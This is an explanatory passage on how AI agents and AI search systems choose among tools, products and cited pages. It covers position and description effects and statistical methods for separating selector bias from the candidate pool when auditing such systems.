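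The last column averages two different distances, so it doesn't measure the share of choices that would have to move, although Blankenstein and colleagues read it that way and put the share at roughly 30 to 40%. A model that always called the same tool would score 0.8 and 0, and one that always called the first tool in the list would score 0 and 0.8. Both average 0.4, so most of these models score close to a model that fixates completely on one tool or position. The separate columns are more useful. Shuffling the list spreads the position effect evenly over a marketplace's providers, leaving only the bias in the first column, where DeepSeek does best and Claude 3.5 Sonnet worst.

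Some groups of tools had a much clearer favourite than others. All the models concentrated heavily on one tool for turning addresses into coordinates, but spread their choices more evenly for identifying a language. Where no tool stood out, the models relied more on position. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and the large Qwen model tended to favour the same tools, so a provider who loses calls from one of them will probably lose calls from the others. *AgentProv* (2026) uses the remaining differences in preference to infer which family of models is running behind an AI service, by offering the service several equivalent tools and recording which ones it chooses.

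Even with equivalent tools, the measured bias depends on the pool. Blankenstein and colleagues gave Qwen3 235B subsets of the five sentiment-analysis tools, and the bias in two-tool subsets varied widely depending on the pair. A selector with fixed weights would also show this variation, because it would choose almost evenly between tools weighted 10 and 9 but strongly favor a tool weighted 10 over one weighted 1.

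### Position in later models

All the models in the table came out between 2023 and 2025. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five newer ones in August and September 2026: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. They built copies of a tool that differ in a single field, so their figures aren't comparable with the distances above, but they leave no doubt that the position effect has survived. When two tools for placing an order differed only in name, all five models called the first one in 92% to 100% of trials. With three tools for filing a software issue, four of the five models called the first one 79% to 96% of the time, where chance would give 33%. (These are not the strongest models of 2026, and the researchers turned the models' extended reasoning off or down to its minimum.)

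Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave agents two tools with identical listings. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini called the first about 86% of the time and the second 14%. In an exploratory test with two neutral listings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the first tool in only 21% of trials. In Li and colleagues' order-placing task, the same model had called the first tool every time when the two differed only in name or description. A model's position effect is evidently not fixed, so one has to measure it with the prompt and tools in use.

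The position effect also looks smaller when the options differ more. Odds of 86 to 14 mean that the first position carries about six times the weight of the second. If one tool's description carried 100 times the weight of the other's, the same position effect would only move that tool's share between 94% and nearly 100%. Wang's results partly follow this pattern. For GPT-5.4-nano, the gap between positions was 72 points with identical listings, 47 with equivalent but different ones, and zero when only one tool covered the region or language in the request. But in another case, where the praised tool had a limit too small for the task, the model favoured the second position by 71 points, a reversal that no fixed position weight could produce.

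### What drives the preference for a tool?

Blankenstein and colleagues changed the tools' text and measured how far the shares moved from their original values, again by total variation distance. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, replacing all the descriptions, including those of the input fields (*parameters*), with random text moved the shares by 0.450. Scrambling only the most popular tool's description moved them by 0.419, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved them by 0.338. Changing only the names had smaller and less predictable effects. The order of importance was the same for GPT-3.5, but the effects were smaller.

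The averages cover groups with very different results. Swapping two tools' descriptions reversed their shares in one group, mainly redistributed calls among the unchanged tools in another, and had almost no effect in a third. Scrambling the descriptions into meaningless text did not make the choices more even. Gemini's distance from a uniform choice rose to about 0.42, so some preference remains that does not depend on what the descriptions mean.

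They also tried to predict each tool's share from seven features, such as its age, the length of its text and the similarity between its description and the requests. Similarity was the best predictor, with correlations of 0.33 for Gemini and 0.41 for Qwen, but only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, which could easily be chance. All seven features together explained 39% of the variation for ToolLLaMA and 14% for GPT-4.1 mini. The GPT-4.1 mini figure means little, because seven random numbers would also explain about 14% of the variation among 50 tools on average.

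Preferences may also come from training. Blankenstein and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, a small model, and trained it further on about 3.5 million tokens of articles, guides and notes that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification tool. The tool's share of calls rose from 0.006 to 0.122 after a third of the training and to 0.128 by the end. This preference comes from the training data rather than the pool, and it shows how a company whose product appears throughout the web's tutorials could gain calls without changing its listing. A second model trained on the same amount of neutral text would show how much of the rise comes from further training alone. The training also brought the tool closer to an equal share of calls, which would have been 0.2.

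### Bias or sound judgement?

The five tools in a group do the same job, but the agent doesn't know that because it sees only their text. Suppose one listing reads "returns temperature and humidity for a given city" and another reads "weather data service". An agent might reasonably put the chance of a useful answer at 95% for the first and 80% for the second. It should then call the first every time, which gives it the highest possible bias score for two tools. Blankenstein and colleagues define bias as favouring a tool for reasons unrelated to its real usefulness, but a clear description is evidence of usefulness, though imperfect. An operator who has checked that both tools work can fairly call the preference a bias, but the same preference is sensible for an agent seeing the tools for the first time.

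One way to tell the two apart is to change a detail that affects whether a tool fits the request and see whether the choice changes. Li and colleagues did this by renaming input fields, which vary widely in practice. They found 78 different sets of fields among 169 public tools called send_email. When they renamed the recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id", the tool's share in a two-tool comparison fell to between 1% and 10%. When they renamed it "receiver", the share stayed between 35% and 51%. This is probably because "recipient_id" suggests an internal code, while the user had supplied an email address. The drop disappeared when both fields had the same written explanation.

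These effects were large. Li and colleagues estimated them with a *conditional logit* model that adjusted for position. In this model, a change with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies a tool's weight by $e^{\beta}$. Among the effects that were clearly different from zero, the median coefficient was 3.82 for parameters, which multiplies the weight by about 46, and 1.48 for the name of the tool's server, which multiplies it by about 4.

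Two further results suggest that the models were using judgement. When a request gave the owner and name of a code repository separately, all five models preferred a tool with separate fields for them. When the request joined them into one path, the preference weakened in every model, and Qwen switched to the tool with a single field. When a user asked to copy somebody in on an email, all five models called the only tool with a CC field, even when it was listed second.

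Wang's experiments show preferences that are much harder to defend. The added text was praise, such as "a world-class weather forecast tool", with no number, unit or capability. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share by 44 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. A checkable specification raised it no more than a single superlative did. Praise also increased calls to tools that couldn't do the job. GPT-5.4-nano called a tool whose numeric limit was too small in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. In the worst case, the task needed a 300 MB file, and the model called a praised tool with a 5 MB limit 80% of the time.

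This happened only with numeric limits. Neither model ever called a tool for the wrong region or language, whether or not the tool was praised. The percentages are rough, because Wang separated the two kinds of limit after seeing the data and the numeric ones cover only a few applications. Still, if a model keeps preferring a tool even when that makes the task fail, the preference is a bias under any baseline an operator is likely to choose.

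### Shopping with everything shuffled

Products are rarely equivalent, so an auditor of a shopping agent has to break the link between a product and its circumstances in another way. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that shows eight products at a time. On every visit the shop shuffled their positions, altered their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" at random. A product that had the label on one visit lacked it on another, so the label's effect can't be due to the product. The researchers then fitted a conditional logit model with a separate term for each product. The results below show what happens to a product with a 10% chance of selection:

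| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews (calculated) | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price higher by 10% (calculated) | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

The calculated rows come from the fitted coefficients. All three models favored cheap, well-rated products with many reviews, as most human shoppers do. They differed in how much weight they gave each attribute, so raising a product's rating by 0.1 helps its seller nearly twice as much with GPT-4.1 as with Claude Sonnet 4.

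Position strongly affected which products the models chose, and the effect varied by model. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second of two rows to the first raised its chances about as much as halving its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset a price increase of only 17%. Claude Sonnet 4 chose products most often from the middle of the top row. If it chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it chose that product about five times as often in the top middle. A move to the top left corner produced only half that increase.

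The position effect remained largely intact when the researchers told the agents to ignore position, which makes it hard to defend this effect also as judgement. The defence would be that the top products on a real shopping site are usually more relevant, and the agents had no way of knowing that the mock shop had shuffled them. The effect also remained when the agents read a plain text list instead of a web page. With the list, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the first place and Gemini the third.

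A later round of the experiment used Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. The models again chose sponsored products less often and endorsed ones more often, and the effects of position still varied between models.

Other shopping studies find weaker position effects. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), a hotel listed fifth was only 3.7 points less likely to be recommended than one listed first. Most of the models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the first hotel by about 26 points. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared language models with people on randomly ordered lists and found that most of the models had a low position bias and people had a higher one. Position can also affect which listings an agent looks at before it chooses. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, studied 7,000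 shopping sessions with five models and found that the agents searched more widely than people do and were least likely to inspect the listings in the middle.

Balancing the order of products can hide a position effect. If an agent always takes the first of two products, and each product comes first half the time, each gets 50% of the choices. The agent then looks indifferent between them, although it hasn't weighed them at all. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) warn about this in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, and also warn that a share near 100% has little room to rise. They had language models choose between two matched products, one of which carried a seller's claim such as "our best-selling model", and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six claims each won at least 95% of the choices, but the price increases needed to offset them ranged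 from 1.6% to 21.4%.

### Text written by machines

Sellers can respond by rewriting their listings. Besbes and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In three quarters of the cases, the change was too small to distinguish from chance, but the largest increase was 23.6 points.

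The rewriting model had seen the rival products and their sales, so its success could be due to good marketing. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito et al., 2025) tested directly whether language models favour text because a language model wrote it. Models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between pairs of consumer products, academic papers or films, with one item described by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently leaned towards the items with machine-written descriptions. To check whether those descriptions were simply better, the researchers also gave people such choices, and people's preference for the machine-written text was weaker. A difference in quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though people's choices are an imperfect measure of quality because people may undervalue a dull but complete description that would serve an agent well.

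This kind of preference complicates attribution because the selector effect then depends on who wrote the listings in the pool. The preference would not show up in the data if every listing were machine-written, and it would be most visible in a mixed marketplace, where small sellers who write their own listings compete with companies that use machine-written ones.

Text and position can also reinforce each other. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market in which six sellers tune their descriptions, a platform tunes its ranking, and a shopping agent chooses by a formula with position effects based on measurements of real models. The quality of what consumers get minus its price fell by 27.0% when only the platform adapted and rose by 9.6% when only the sellers did, because the better sellers could afford more promotion. When both adapted, it fell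 by 37.1%, more than twice the 17.4% fall that the two separate effects add up to. However, Affonso built part of this interaction into the formula by making a seller's text more effective in prominent positions, and no language model took part in the simulation.

### Filter first, then choose at random

Blankenstein and colleagues propose a simple way to reduce bias in tool choice. A small language model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and the list of tools and picks out every tool that can do the job. The system then draws one of these at random and gives the agent only that one. With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, the distance from a uniform choice fell from 0.338 to 0.108 for tools and from 0.422 to 0.079 for positions in the list.

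This repair depends on how well the filter identifies suitable tools. One test used 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools, two to five of them suitable. Of the tools the filter named, 99.6% were suitable (its *precision*), but it named only 88.6% of the suitable tools (its *recall*), leaving out about one in nine. The random draw can't pick the tools that the filter left out, so the selector's bias has become a bias of the pool.

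This is worst when few tools are suitable. With two suitable tools, recall was 0.77, and the filter named exactly the right pair for 54% of the requests. Since it included almost no unsuitable tools, these two figures imply that it named just one of the two for the other 46%, so the random draw had only one tool to pick from. If the filter always leaves out the same tool in those cases, that tool gets 27% of the calls instead of 50%. If it leaves out each equally often, both get 50%. Recall is 0.77 either way, so an operator needs the recall for each tool separately.

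A random draw also gives a slow or unreliable tool as many calls as a good one, which is acceptable only if the suitable tools are equivalent. It would not suit a shopper who wants the cheapest adequate lamp. Wang's alternative is to change what the agent reads. Showing capabilities and limits as separate fields, without the sales text, raised GPT-5.4-nano's rate of choosing a tool with a sufficient limit from 49% to 88%. Most of the gain came from removing praise, since the rate was already 84% with ordinary descriptions that contained none.

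### When one choice supplies the next pool

Agents usually make several choices in a row, and an early one can determine the options for a later one. Suppose an agent books hotels and can call two search tools. Of tool A's results, 80% are chain hotels, and of tool B's, 40%. With the tools in shuffled order, the agent calls A 75% of the time. It then books one of the hotels in the results and gives each chain hotel three times the weight of an independent one. Replacing either choice with a random one gives four possible shares:

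| Search tool chosen | Hotel chosen | Bookings at chain hotels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | At random | 60.0% |
| By the agent | At random | 70.0% |
| At random | By the agent | 79.5% |
| By the agent | By the agent | 85.9% |

Making the tool choice neutral would lower the hotel chains' share by 6.4 points, making the hotel choice neutral would lower it by 15.9, and doing both would lower it by 25.9. The remaining 60% share comes from the tools' results. If only half of all suitable hotels belong to chains, another 10 points of the skew are due to the companies that run the search tools.

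The agent's preference for tool A is a selector effect in the first step and a pool effect in the second. An auditor who starts with the search results finds that 70% of the hotels are from chains and may attribute the whole share to the tools. With a neutral choice of tool, the share would have been 60%, so 10 of the 70 percentage points come from the agent.

A log of completed bookings can't separate these causes, because the log contains each request with only the tool the agent happened to call. Three sets of runs can:

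1. Offer the agent both tools in both orders, and record which one it calls.
2. Call both tools for every request and save the results. Then give the agent each saved list in shuffled order, as if it had called that tool, and record which hotel it books.
3. Repeat the second set with the labels exchanged, so that tool A's results appear under tool B's name.

The first set gives the 75%. The second gives the share of bookings that go to chains, which would be 92.3% with tool A's results and 66.7% with tool B's. The random hotel choice needs no further runs. The auditor should combine the figures for each request before averaging across requests. Otherwise, if the agent prefers tool A mainly for airport hotels, where there are few independents, the calculation would miss the connection between the choice of tool and the number of independents available.

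The third set tests whether the choice of tool affects the booking other than through the list of hotels it returns. The tool's name stays in the agent's context, and an agent that reads "LuxuryStays" above the results may book differently from one that reads "BudgetBeds". If the bookings change with the name, the agent's weight on chain hotels depends on which tool it called, and each of the four shares in the table needs to be measured with that tool's name above the results.

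Finally, the auditor can compare the combined figure of 85.9% with the share in ordinary, uninterrupted bookings. A gap would mean that the agent does something in real use that the separate runs exclude. It might call the second tool after rejecting the first list, which merges the two pools, or word its search differently for each tool, which also shapes the pool.

Often an agent draws up a shortlist and a person makes the final choice. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) models this with one set of weights for the AI's ranking and another for the customer's choice. In the hotel example, the agent's shortlist would be the customer's pool, and an auditor who counted only bookings would attribute the customer's preference for chain hotels to the agent. The auditor can avoid this error by recording the shortlist as well as the booking.

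## What can be inferred when the pool is hidden or was not assigned at random?

An auditor who can run an agent can shuffle its options, but in records of past choices the options were rarely shuffled. An earlier stage usually picked each pool to suit the request, and in commercial AI search outsiders may never see the pool.

### Estimating preferences from past choices

The usual tool is the *conditional logit* model, which several of the tool and shopping studies fitted. It gives each option $i$ in a pool $C$ a utility $u_i$, a number for how strongly the selector favours it, and sets the chance of selection to

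$$\Pr(i\mid C)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j\in C}e^{u_j}}.$$

The numerator is the option's weight, like $w$ in the two-number model, so raising the utility by 1.10 triples the weight. Analysts can estimate a separate utility for each option or compute utilities from features, for example $u_i=\theta_1\times\text{price}_i+\theta_2\times\text{rating}_i$.

In this model, the ratio between two options' chances is the same in every pool that contains both. An analyst can therefore combine pools. Suppose a search engine cites one page per answer. It picks site A over site B 75% of the time when they are the only candidates, and B over C two thirds of the time. A has three times B's weight and B has twice C's, so A should beat C six times out of seven, even if no pool ever contained both. (The prediction can fail for a selector that reacts to what else is in the pool, such as a re-ranker with a fixed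 target.)

Data *identify* a preference if only one value would fit a large enough sample. Identifying separate utilities requires a chain of shared pools that links the options, as B links A and C. If some pools contain only news sites and the others only shops, no number of choices will show how the selector would weigh a news site against a shop. Identifying the effect of a feature requires the feature to vary within pools. If one pool is entirely in English and another entirely in Icelandic, language multiplies every weight in a pool by the same factor, which cancels in the formula.

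If an option never entered a pool, an analyst can't learn from the recorded choices how the selector would treat it, because its utility could take any value without changing the probability of those choices. The analyst can still use the option's features to predict how the selector would treat it, but only by assuming that the selector would treat it like other options with the same features. If the pools did contain the option and the selector never chose it, the data put an upper limit on its weight.

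### Cats, dogs and fish

Even when every pool is recorded, the model can give wrong answers if the pools depended on who was choosing. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) illustrates this with people choosing a pet. A quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose one 75% of the time. Nobody wants a fish, and having one in the pool doesn't affect how anyone chooses between a cat and a dog.

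The pools are not random. Three quarters of the cat people see a cat and a dog, and the other quarter see a cat, a dog and a fish. For dog people the proportions are reversed. In a population of 1,600, this gives:

| Pool | Cat people | Dog people | Choose a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 300 | 300 | 300 of 600 (50%) |
| Cat, dog, fish | 100 | 900 | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |

If everyone chose from the same pool, 62.5% would choose a dog whether or not the pool included a fish. But the larger pool, which includes the fish, went to more dog people, so someone who sees only the pools and the choices would conclude that a fish makes dogs more attractive. Tomlinson and colleagues call this *choice-set confounding*.

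The recorded shares for each pool match the population's average preferences if pools don't depend on the chooser or if all choosers have the same preferences. If neither condition holds, as here, the shares can differ from those averages.

With an AI selector, preferences can vary by request rather than by chooser, because the same model may favour different sources for different questions. Suppose half of a search engine's questions are about elections and half are about phones. The retriever finds a page from the national broadcaster for 90% of the election questions and 10% of the phone questions. When the retriever finds such a page, the model cites it in 50% of election answers and 10% of phone answers. An auditor who divides the number of times the broadcaster is cited by the number of times its pages are retrieved gets 46%. If every question came with a page from the broadcaster,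 the model would cite it 30% of the time.

The effect also appears in real data. In a survey of commuters in San Francisco, 72% of the 1,661 people who could drive, share a car or take public transport drove alone. Among the 829 who could also cycle, 83% drove alone. If people's preferences are fixed and their options don't depend on those preferences, adding an option can't increase the share who choose any of the others. Earlier researchers had read such results as *context effects*, in which the pool itself changes what people want. But the people who compiled the data had inferred each person's options from the survey answers. For example, they counted driving as available only to people with a licence and a car in the household. Once Tomlinson and colleagues included the commuters' characteristics in the model, the context effects were no longer statistically significant. The evidence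 is clearer for a companion survey of shopping trips (p = 0.36) than for commuting (p = 0.08).

Choice-set confounding can provably produce any pattern of choices, even if every chooser has fixed preferences. So without information about the choosers or requests, one can't tell from recorded choices whether a selector reacts to the make-up of the pool or just gets different pools for different requests.

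### Correcting for how the pools arose

One correction, *inverse probability weighting*, weights each choice by the inverse of the probability that this chooser would get that pool. A cat person had a 3/4 chance of seeing two animals, so each one who did counts as 4/3 of a person. A dog person had a 1/4 chance, so each one who did counts as four people. The 300 cat people and 300 dog people in the first row of the table then stand for 400 and 1,200, which is the whole population. After weighting, $75\times\tfrac{4}{3}+225\times4=1{,}000$ of the 1,600 choose a dog, or 62.5%. The second row gives the same figure.

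The method assumes that the recorded characteristics explain every link between choosers and pools, and that every kind of chooser has some chance of getting every pool. Tomlinson and colleagues consider the first assumption reasonable for a recommender if the analyst has the same information about users that the recommender had. An operator may have that information, but an outsider seldom does. The second assumption is a serious obstacle in AI search. A retriever that always returns the same ten pages for a query gives all other pages a probability of zero, and weighting the observed choices cannot make up for the missing ones.

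The other main correction is *regression*, which includes the chooser's characteristics in the utility. It requires that these characteristics fully describe preferences and that the model has the right form. If so, it recovers individual preferences as well as averages. An analyst can combine the two methods so that either set of assumptions is enough, but the estimates are less precise.

Tomlinson and colleagues first tested the corrections on simulated choices. As they made the pools depend more on preferences, ordinary models got better at predicting choices from similar pools and worse at predicting choices from random ones. Weighting improved the simpler models' predictions for random pools. Regression with the correct model needed no weighting.

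Tomlinson and colleagues then weighted hotel bookings on Expedia, using details of each search such as the number of adults and children. This sharply reduced the apparent dislike of high prices. They give a plausible explanation, which is that if the site already shows hotels that match what a person wants, price is most of what remains to choose by. An auditor who ignored this would overstate how much the chooser cares about price in general. But they have no record of what people would book from a random list, so they can't check the corrected figures. The models also fitted the weighted data much better, which they take as support for the correction. But choices from random lists may simply be easier to predict, since many of the hotels would be unsuitable.

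When there is no information about the choosers, their pools can be used to group them. On data from online shops, Tomlinson and colleagues grouped shopping sessions by the items people had viewed and fitted a separate model to each group. This approach described purchases better than a method that looked for groups in the purchases alone. Their method can predict choices only for choosers who are already in the data.

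### When nobody recorded the pools

Researchers can sometimes narrow down the preferences even when the pools are missing altogether. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) assumes nothing about how the pools arose except that each contains at least a known number of options.

Suppose a model can cite one of three sites, A, B or C, and always cites its favourite among those in the pool. It cites A in 70% of answers, B in 25% and C in 5%. If every pool contains at least two of the sites, the model never cites its least favourite, so A can be its least favourite only when it cites B or C, which is at most 30% of the questions. The same reasoning gives a limit of 75% for B and 95% for C.

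These limits are wide. C could be the model's favourite for every question but be missing from 95% of the pools. If every pool contained all three sites, the shares would match the model's first choices exactly. We could infer nothing about those choices from the shares if a pool could contain just one site.

More generally, with $N$ possible options and pools of at least $k$, the choice is one of the selector's $N-k+1$ favourites. Barseghyan and colleagues turn this into limits on how often the selector can prefer each option, and rule out every set of preferences that would break those limits. They applied this method to households' choices of car insurance deductible, where the menu is short and prices differ between households. Some earlier studies had estimated implausibly high risk aversion. They found that low aversion was enough to explain the choices, provided that more than three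 in four households chose from less than the full menu, so a restricted pool can be mistaken for a strong preference.

The web is a much harder case. Suppose 10,000 pages could answer a question, and the model reads 26 of them and cites the one it ranks highest. That page could be anywhere from first to 9,975th in the model's ranking of all 10,000. An audit of AI search therefore needs either some evidence about the pool or much stronger assumptions.

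### AI search, seen through its citations

Most audits of AI search have only the citations. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 of them from 12 models, collected between March and May 2025 on a site where people compare answers from two AI search systems. About 9% linked to news outlets. The political leaning of an outlet comes from the party registration of the Twitter users who shared its stories:

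| Share of news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| The company's 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |

OpenAI's models cited about 48 left-leaning sources for every right-leaning one. As in the two-number model, either a lopsided pool or a biased selector could produce this ratio. The lean remained after Yang adjusted for the question's topic and purpose and the user's country, so it probably comes from the systems more than from what people ask. But each system includes both the search and the language model, and Yang says an observational study can't separate the two.

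Models from the same company cited very similar sets of outlets (similarity scores of 0.82 to 0.99, compared with 0.11 to 0.58 for models from different companies). A shared search index would explain this, but so would shared training data.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, face the same limit in studying a different skew, toward machine-written pages. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and ran the text of the cited pages through a detector of machine-written text. About 16% of the pages were probably machine-written, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The language model may prefer such pages, since earlier tests found that models favour machine-written descriptions, but Copilot's search may also just return more of them.

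### The broadcaster that an Icelandic service never cited

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. At the time, Iceland was preparing for a referendum on whether to resume talks about joining. The service, built on Google's Gemini models, answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles that experts wrote between 2011 and 2013 and once from the open web.

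Reviewers judged that 91.5% of the web answers addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of the answers from the curated articles. The cause of the failures in the curated version is easy to find because the pool is known, and most of the failed answers stated that the articles lacked the information. The web version had weaker sources. Reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 65 of the 187 web answers they read. They flagged a source in 16 of 262 curated answers, but there they checked only whether it was out of date, so the two rates aren't comparable.

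The web version also never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source, in any of its 287 answers. Einarsson and colleagues describe the system as having passed over a strong source. That wording suggests a choice by the model, but at least four things could have happened:

| Explanation | Page in the search index? | Returned by the search? | Text reached the model? |
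|---|---|---|---|
| RÚV blocked the search engine's crawler | No | No | No |
| The search failed to find the page | Yes | No | No |
| The search found it, but the system couldn't open it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model read it and cited others | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The paper can't distinguish these because it analyses the sources in the finished answers, not the pages that the search returned. What we can infer about the model from the zero citations depends on how many pools contained RÚV. If all 287 did, and the answers are treated as independent, the chance that the model cites RÚV when it can is below about 1% (with 95% confidence). If only five did, the upper limit is 45%, and if none did, the result puts no limit on that chance.

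A second experiment in the same paper, designed to test a list of trusted websites in the prompt, narrows the possible explanations. Einarsson and colleagues reran the same questions with Gemini 3 Pro, with and without the list, within a few days of the original run. The list, which did not include RÚV, raised the share of citations to listed sites from 12% to only 21%. RÚV got 50 citations both with and without the list, about 4% of the total each time.

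Neither a permanent block on RÚV's pages nor a fixed aversion in the model can explain this. Chance can't either, since at a 4% rate the 1,088 sources in the reviewed web answers alone should include more than 40 citations of RÚV. The two runs took place on different dates, and the model had to list its sources differently. In the original run it wrote reference lists into its answers, while the later one used a structured format, with redirecting links traced to their final pages. Some citations of RÚV could have gone uncounted in the first run, but citations of other sources changed too. Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster opposed to EU membership, appeared in 30 of the original answers but got only 10 citations in each later run. A temporary fault, different search results and a different choice by the model all remain possible explanations. Einarsson and colleagues sensibly conclude that an audit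 of one configuration may not hold for another, even with the same model and nearly the same prompt.

### Substitutes for the hidden pool

An auditor can try to replace the missing pool with results from an ordinary search engine, but Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, show that this works badly. They sent 651 questions about home internet in the United States to a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, whose developer interface lists the pages its search returned. Of these pages, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 results and 99% from Bing's top 30. Google's results also missed 93% of the pages cited by Google's own model, Gemini. Chen and Koudas searched with the queries the models had written, so differences in wording can't explain the gap.

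Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, tried two substitutes for the pool behind the consumer version of ChatGPT, Google's results and the candidates from OpenAI's developer interface. They ran 80 questions 20 times each. The figures show how much of what ChatGPT cited was in the substitute pool:

| Substitute pool | Pages, GPT-5.3 | Pages, GPT-5.5 | Sites, GPT-5.3 | Sites, GPT-5.5 |
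|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 9.4% | 6.4% | 26.1% | 22.8% |
| OpenAI's developer interface | 22.9% | 22.5% | 38.3% | 38.1% |
| Both together | 28.3% | 26.2% | 50.3% | 48.7% |

Almost three quarters of the cited pages are outside even the combined pool. A conditional logit can't use a choice that its pool doesn't contain, so the auditor would have to drop those citations and keep only the ones that most resemble Google's or the developer interface's results. An audit of whole sites instead of pages would still lose half.

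Giving the model a fixed set of pages avoids the problem, as in the controlled retrieval systems described earlier. *CITECHOICE* (2026) saves snapshots of web pages and has a model answer from them repeatedly, without telling it that the test compares documents. Chen and Koudas showed models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and varied the order. OpenAI's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, while the order had little effect on Gemini's model. In another test, they assigned brand names to product profiles at random and told the model that the names carried no information. The same profile reached the top three in 80% of answers under one brand name and 39% under another.

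These effects come from the selector alone, but they don't show how much of a skew in the live service the selector causes, because that depends on the real pools. In the home internet data, how often the search returned a page and ranked it near the top explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website. Fourteen page features, such as length and how well the title matched the questions, explained 2.8%.

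### What logs of retrieved pages add

An auditor who has the list of pages that the search returned can fit the conditional logit to real pools. In Chen and Koudas's logs, the OpenAI model had an average of 26 pages per question to choose from and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. At equal rank, a page from an internet provider's own site had 1.71 times the odds of being cited, and a Reddit thread had 0.30 times the odds. An auditor who had only the citations would not know that the search often returned Reddit threads that the model then left out.

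These odds could still be confounded. The model writes its own search queries, and it included a brand in them in 67% of cases when it already associated that brand with the question, compared with 11% when it didn't. Whatever makes the model search for a brand may also make it cite the brand, so we can't assume that either of Tomlinson and colleagues' two conditions holds.

Repeating the same question helps to some extent. Jiang and colleagues recovered ChatGPT's candidates from the data it streams to the browser, and found that over 40% of the pages for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs. A single log is therefore a poor record of what the model might have seen. But this variation also gives the auditor different pools for the same question, and comparing them removes confounding from differences between questions. The model's choice of search terms in each run still confounds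 the comparison, unless the auditor compares runs with the same terms.

A log is only useful if it includes the rejected pages. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) warns that companies, and OpenAI in particular, seemed to trim their logs to the pages they considered relevant. It also found that 7% of the citations by GPT-4o models were missing from the logs. In Chen and Koudas's later data, all 22,315 cited pages were in the list, but this could also happen if a company trimmed the list and then added every cited page.

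Trimming the log of search results can completely hide a model's bias. Suppose a search returns 15 local and 15 foreign pages, and the model cites one local page and five foreign ones, which is 7% of the local pages and 33% of the foreign ones. If the log keeps only two local pages and ten foreign ones, including all six cited pages, the citation rate appears to be 50% for both groups.

### What an operator would need to record

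To tell a selector effect from a pool effect after the fact, an operator of an AI search service would need at least the following for each answer:

- the request, any user data that influenced the search, and the queries that the model wrote;
- every page that the search returned, in order, with the reason if the system filtered it out or couldn't open it;
- the text that reached the model, in the order in which the model read it;
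- the pages that the answer cited;
- the versions of the model, prompt, search system and index.

The operator can store one copy of each version of a page and log a reference to it for each answer. To detect a blocked crawler, it also needs a record of which sites its index could not reach. If the system includes some candidates at random, the log should contain each one's probability of inclusion, so that inverse probability weighting doesn't have to rely on estimates. A small random share would also provide evidence about pages that the search would otherwise never return.

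Some operators can't record the candidate pool themselves. When Chen and Koudas used Gemini with Google Search, the developer interface returned the queries and the sources used in the answer, but no ranked list of candidates. The operator of a public service built on such an interface can't see which pages the model rejected, and would have to ask the supplier for them or run its own search.

Researchers in the EU may be able to demand such records. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data, including non-public data, from very large online platforms and search engines. These are services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as effects on elections and public debate, or the measures against them. Requests go through a national regulator.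 Logs of retrieved and rejected pages can therefore fall under Article 40 if a designated service has them.

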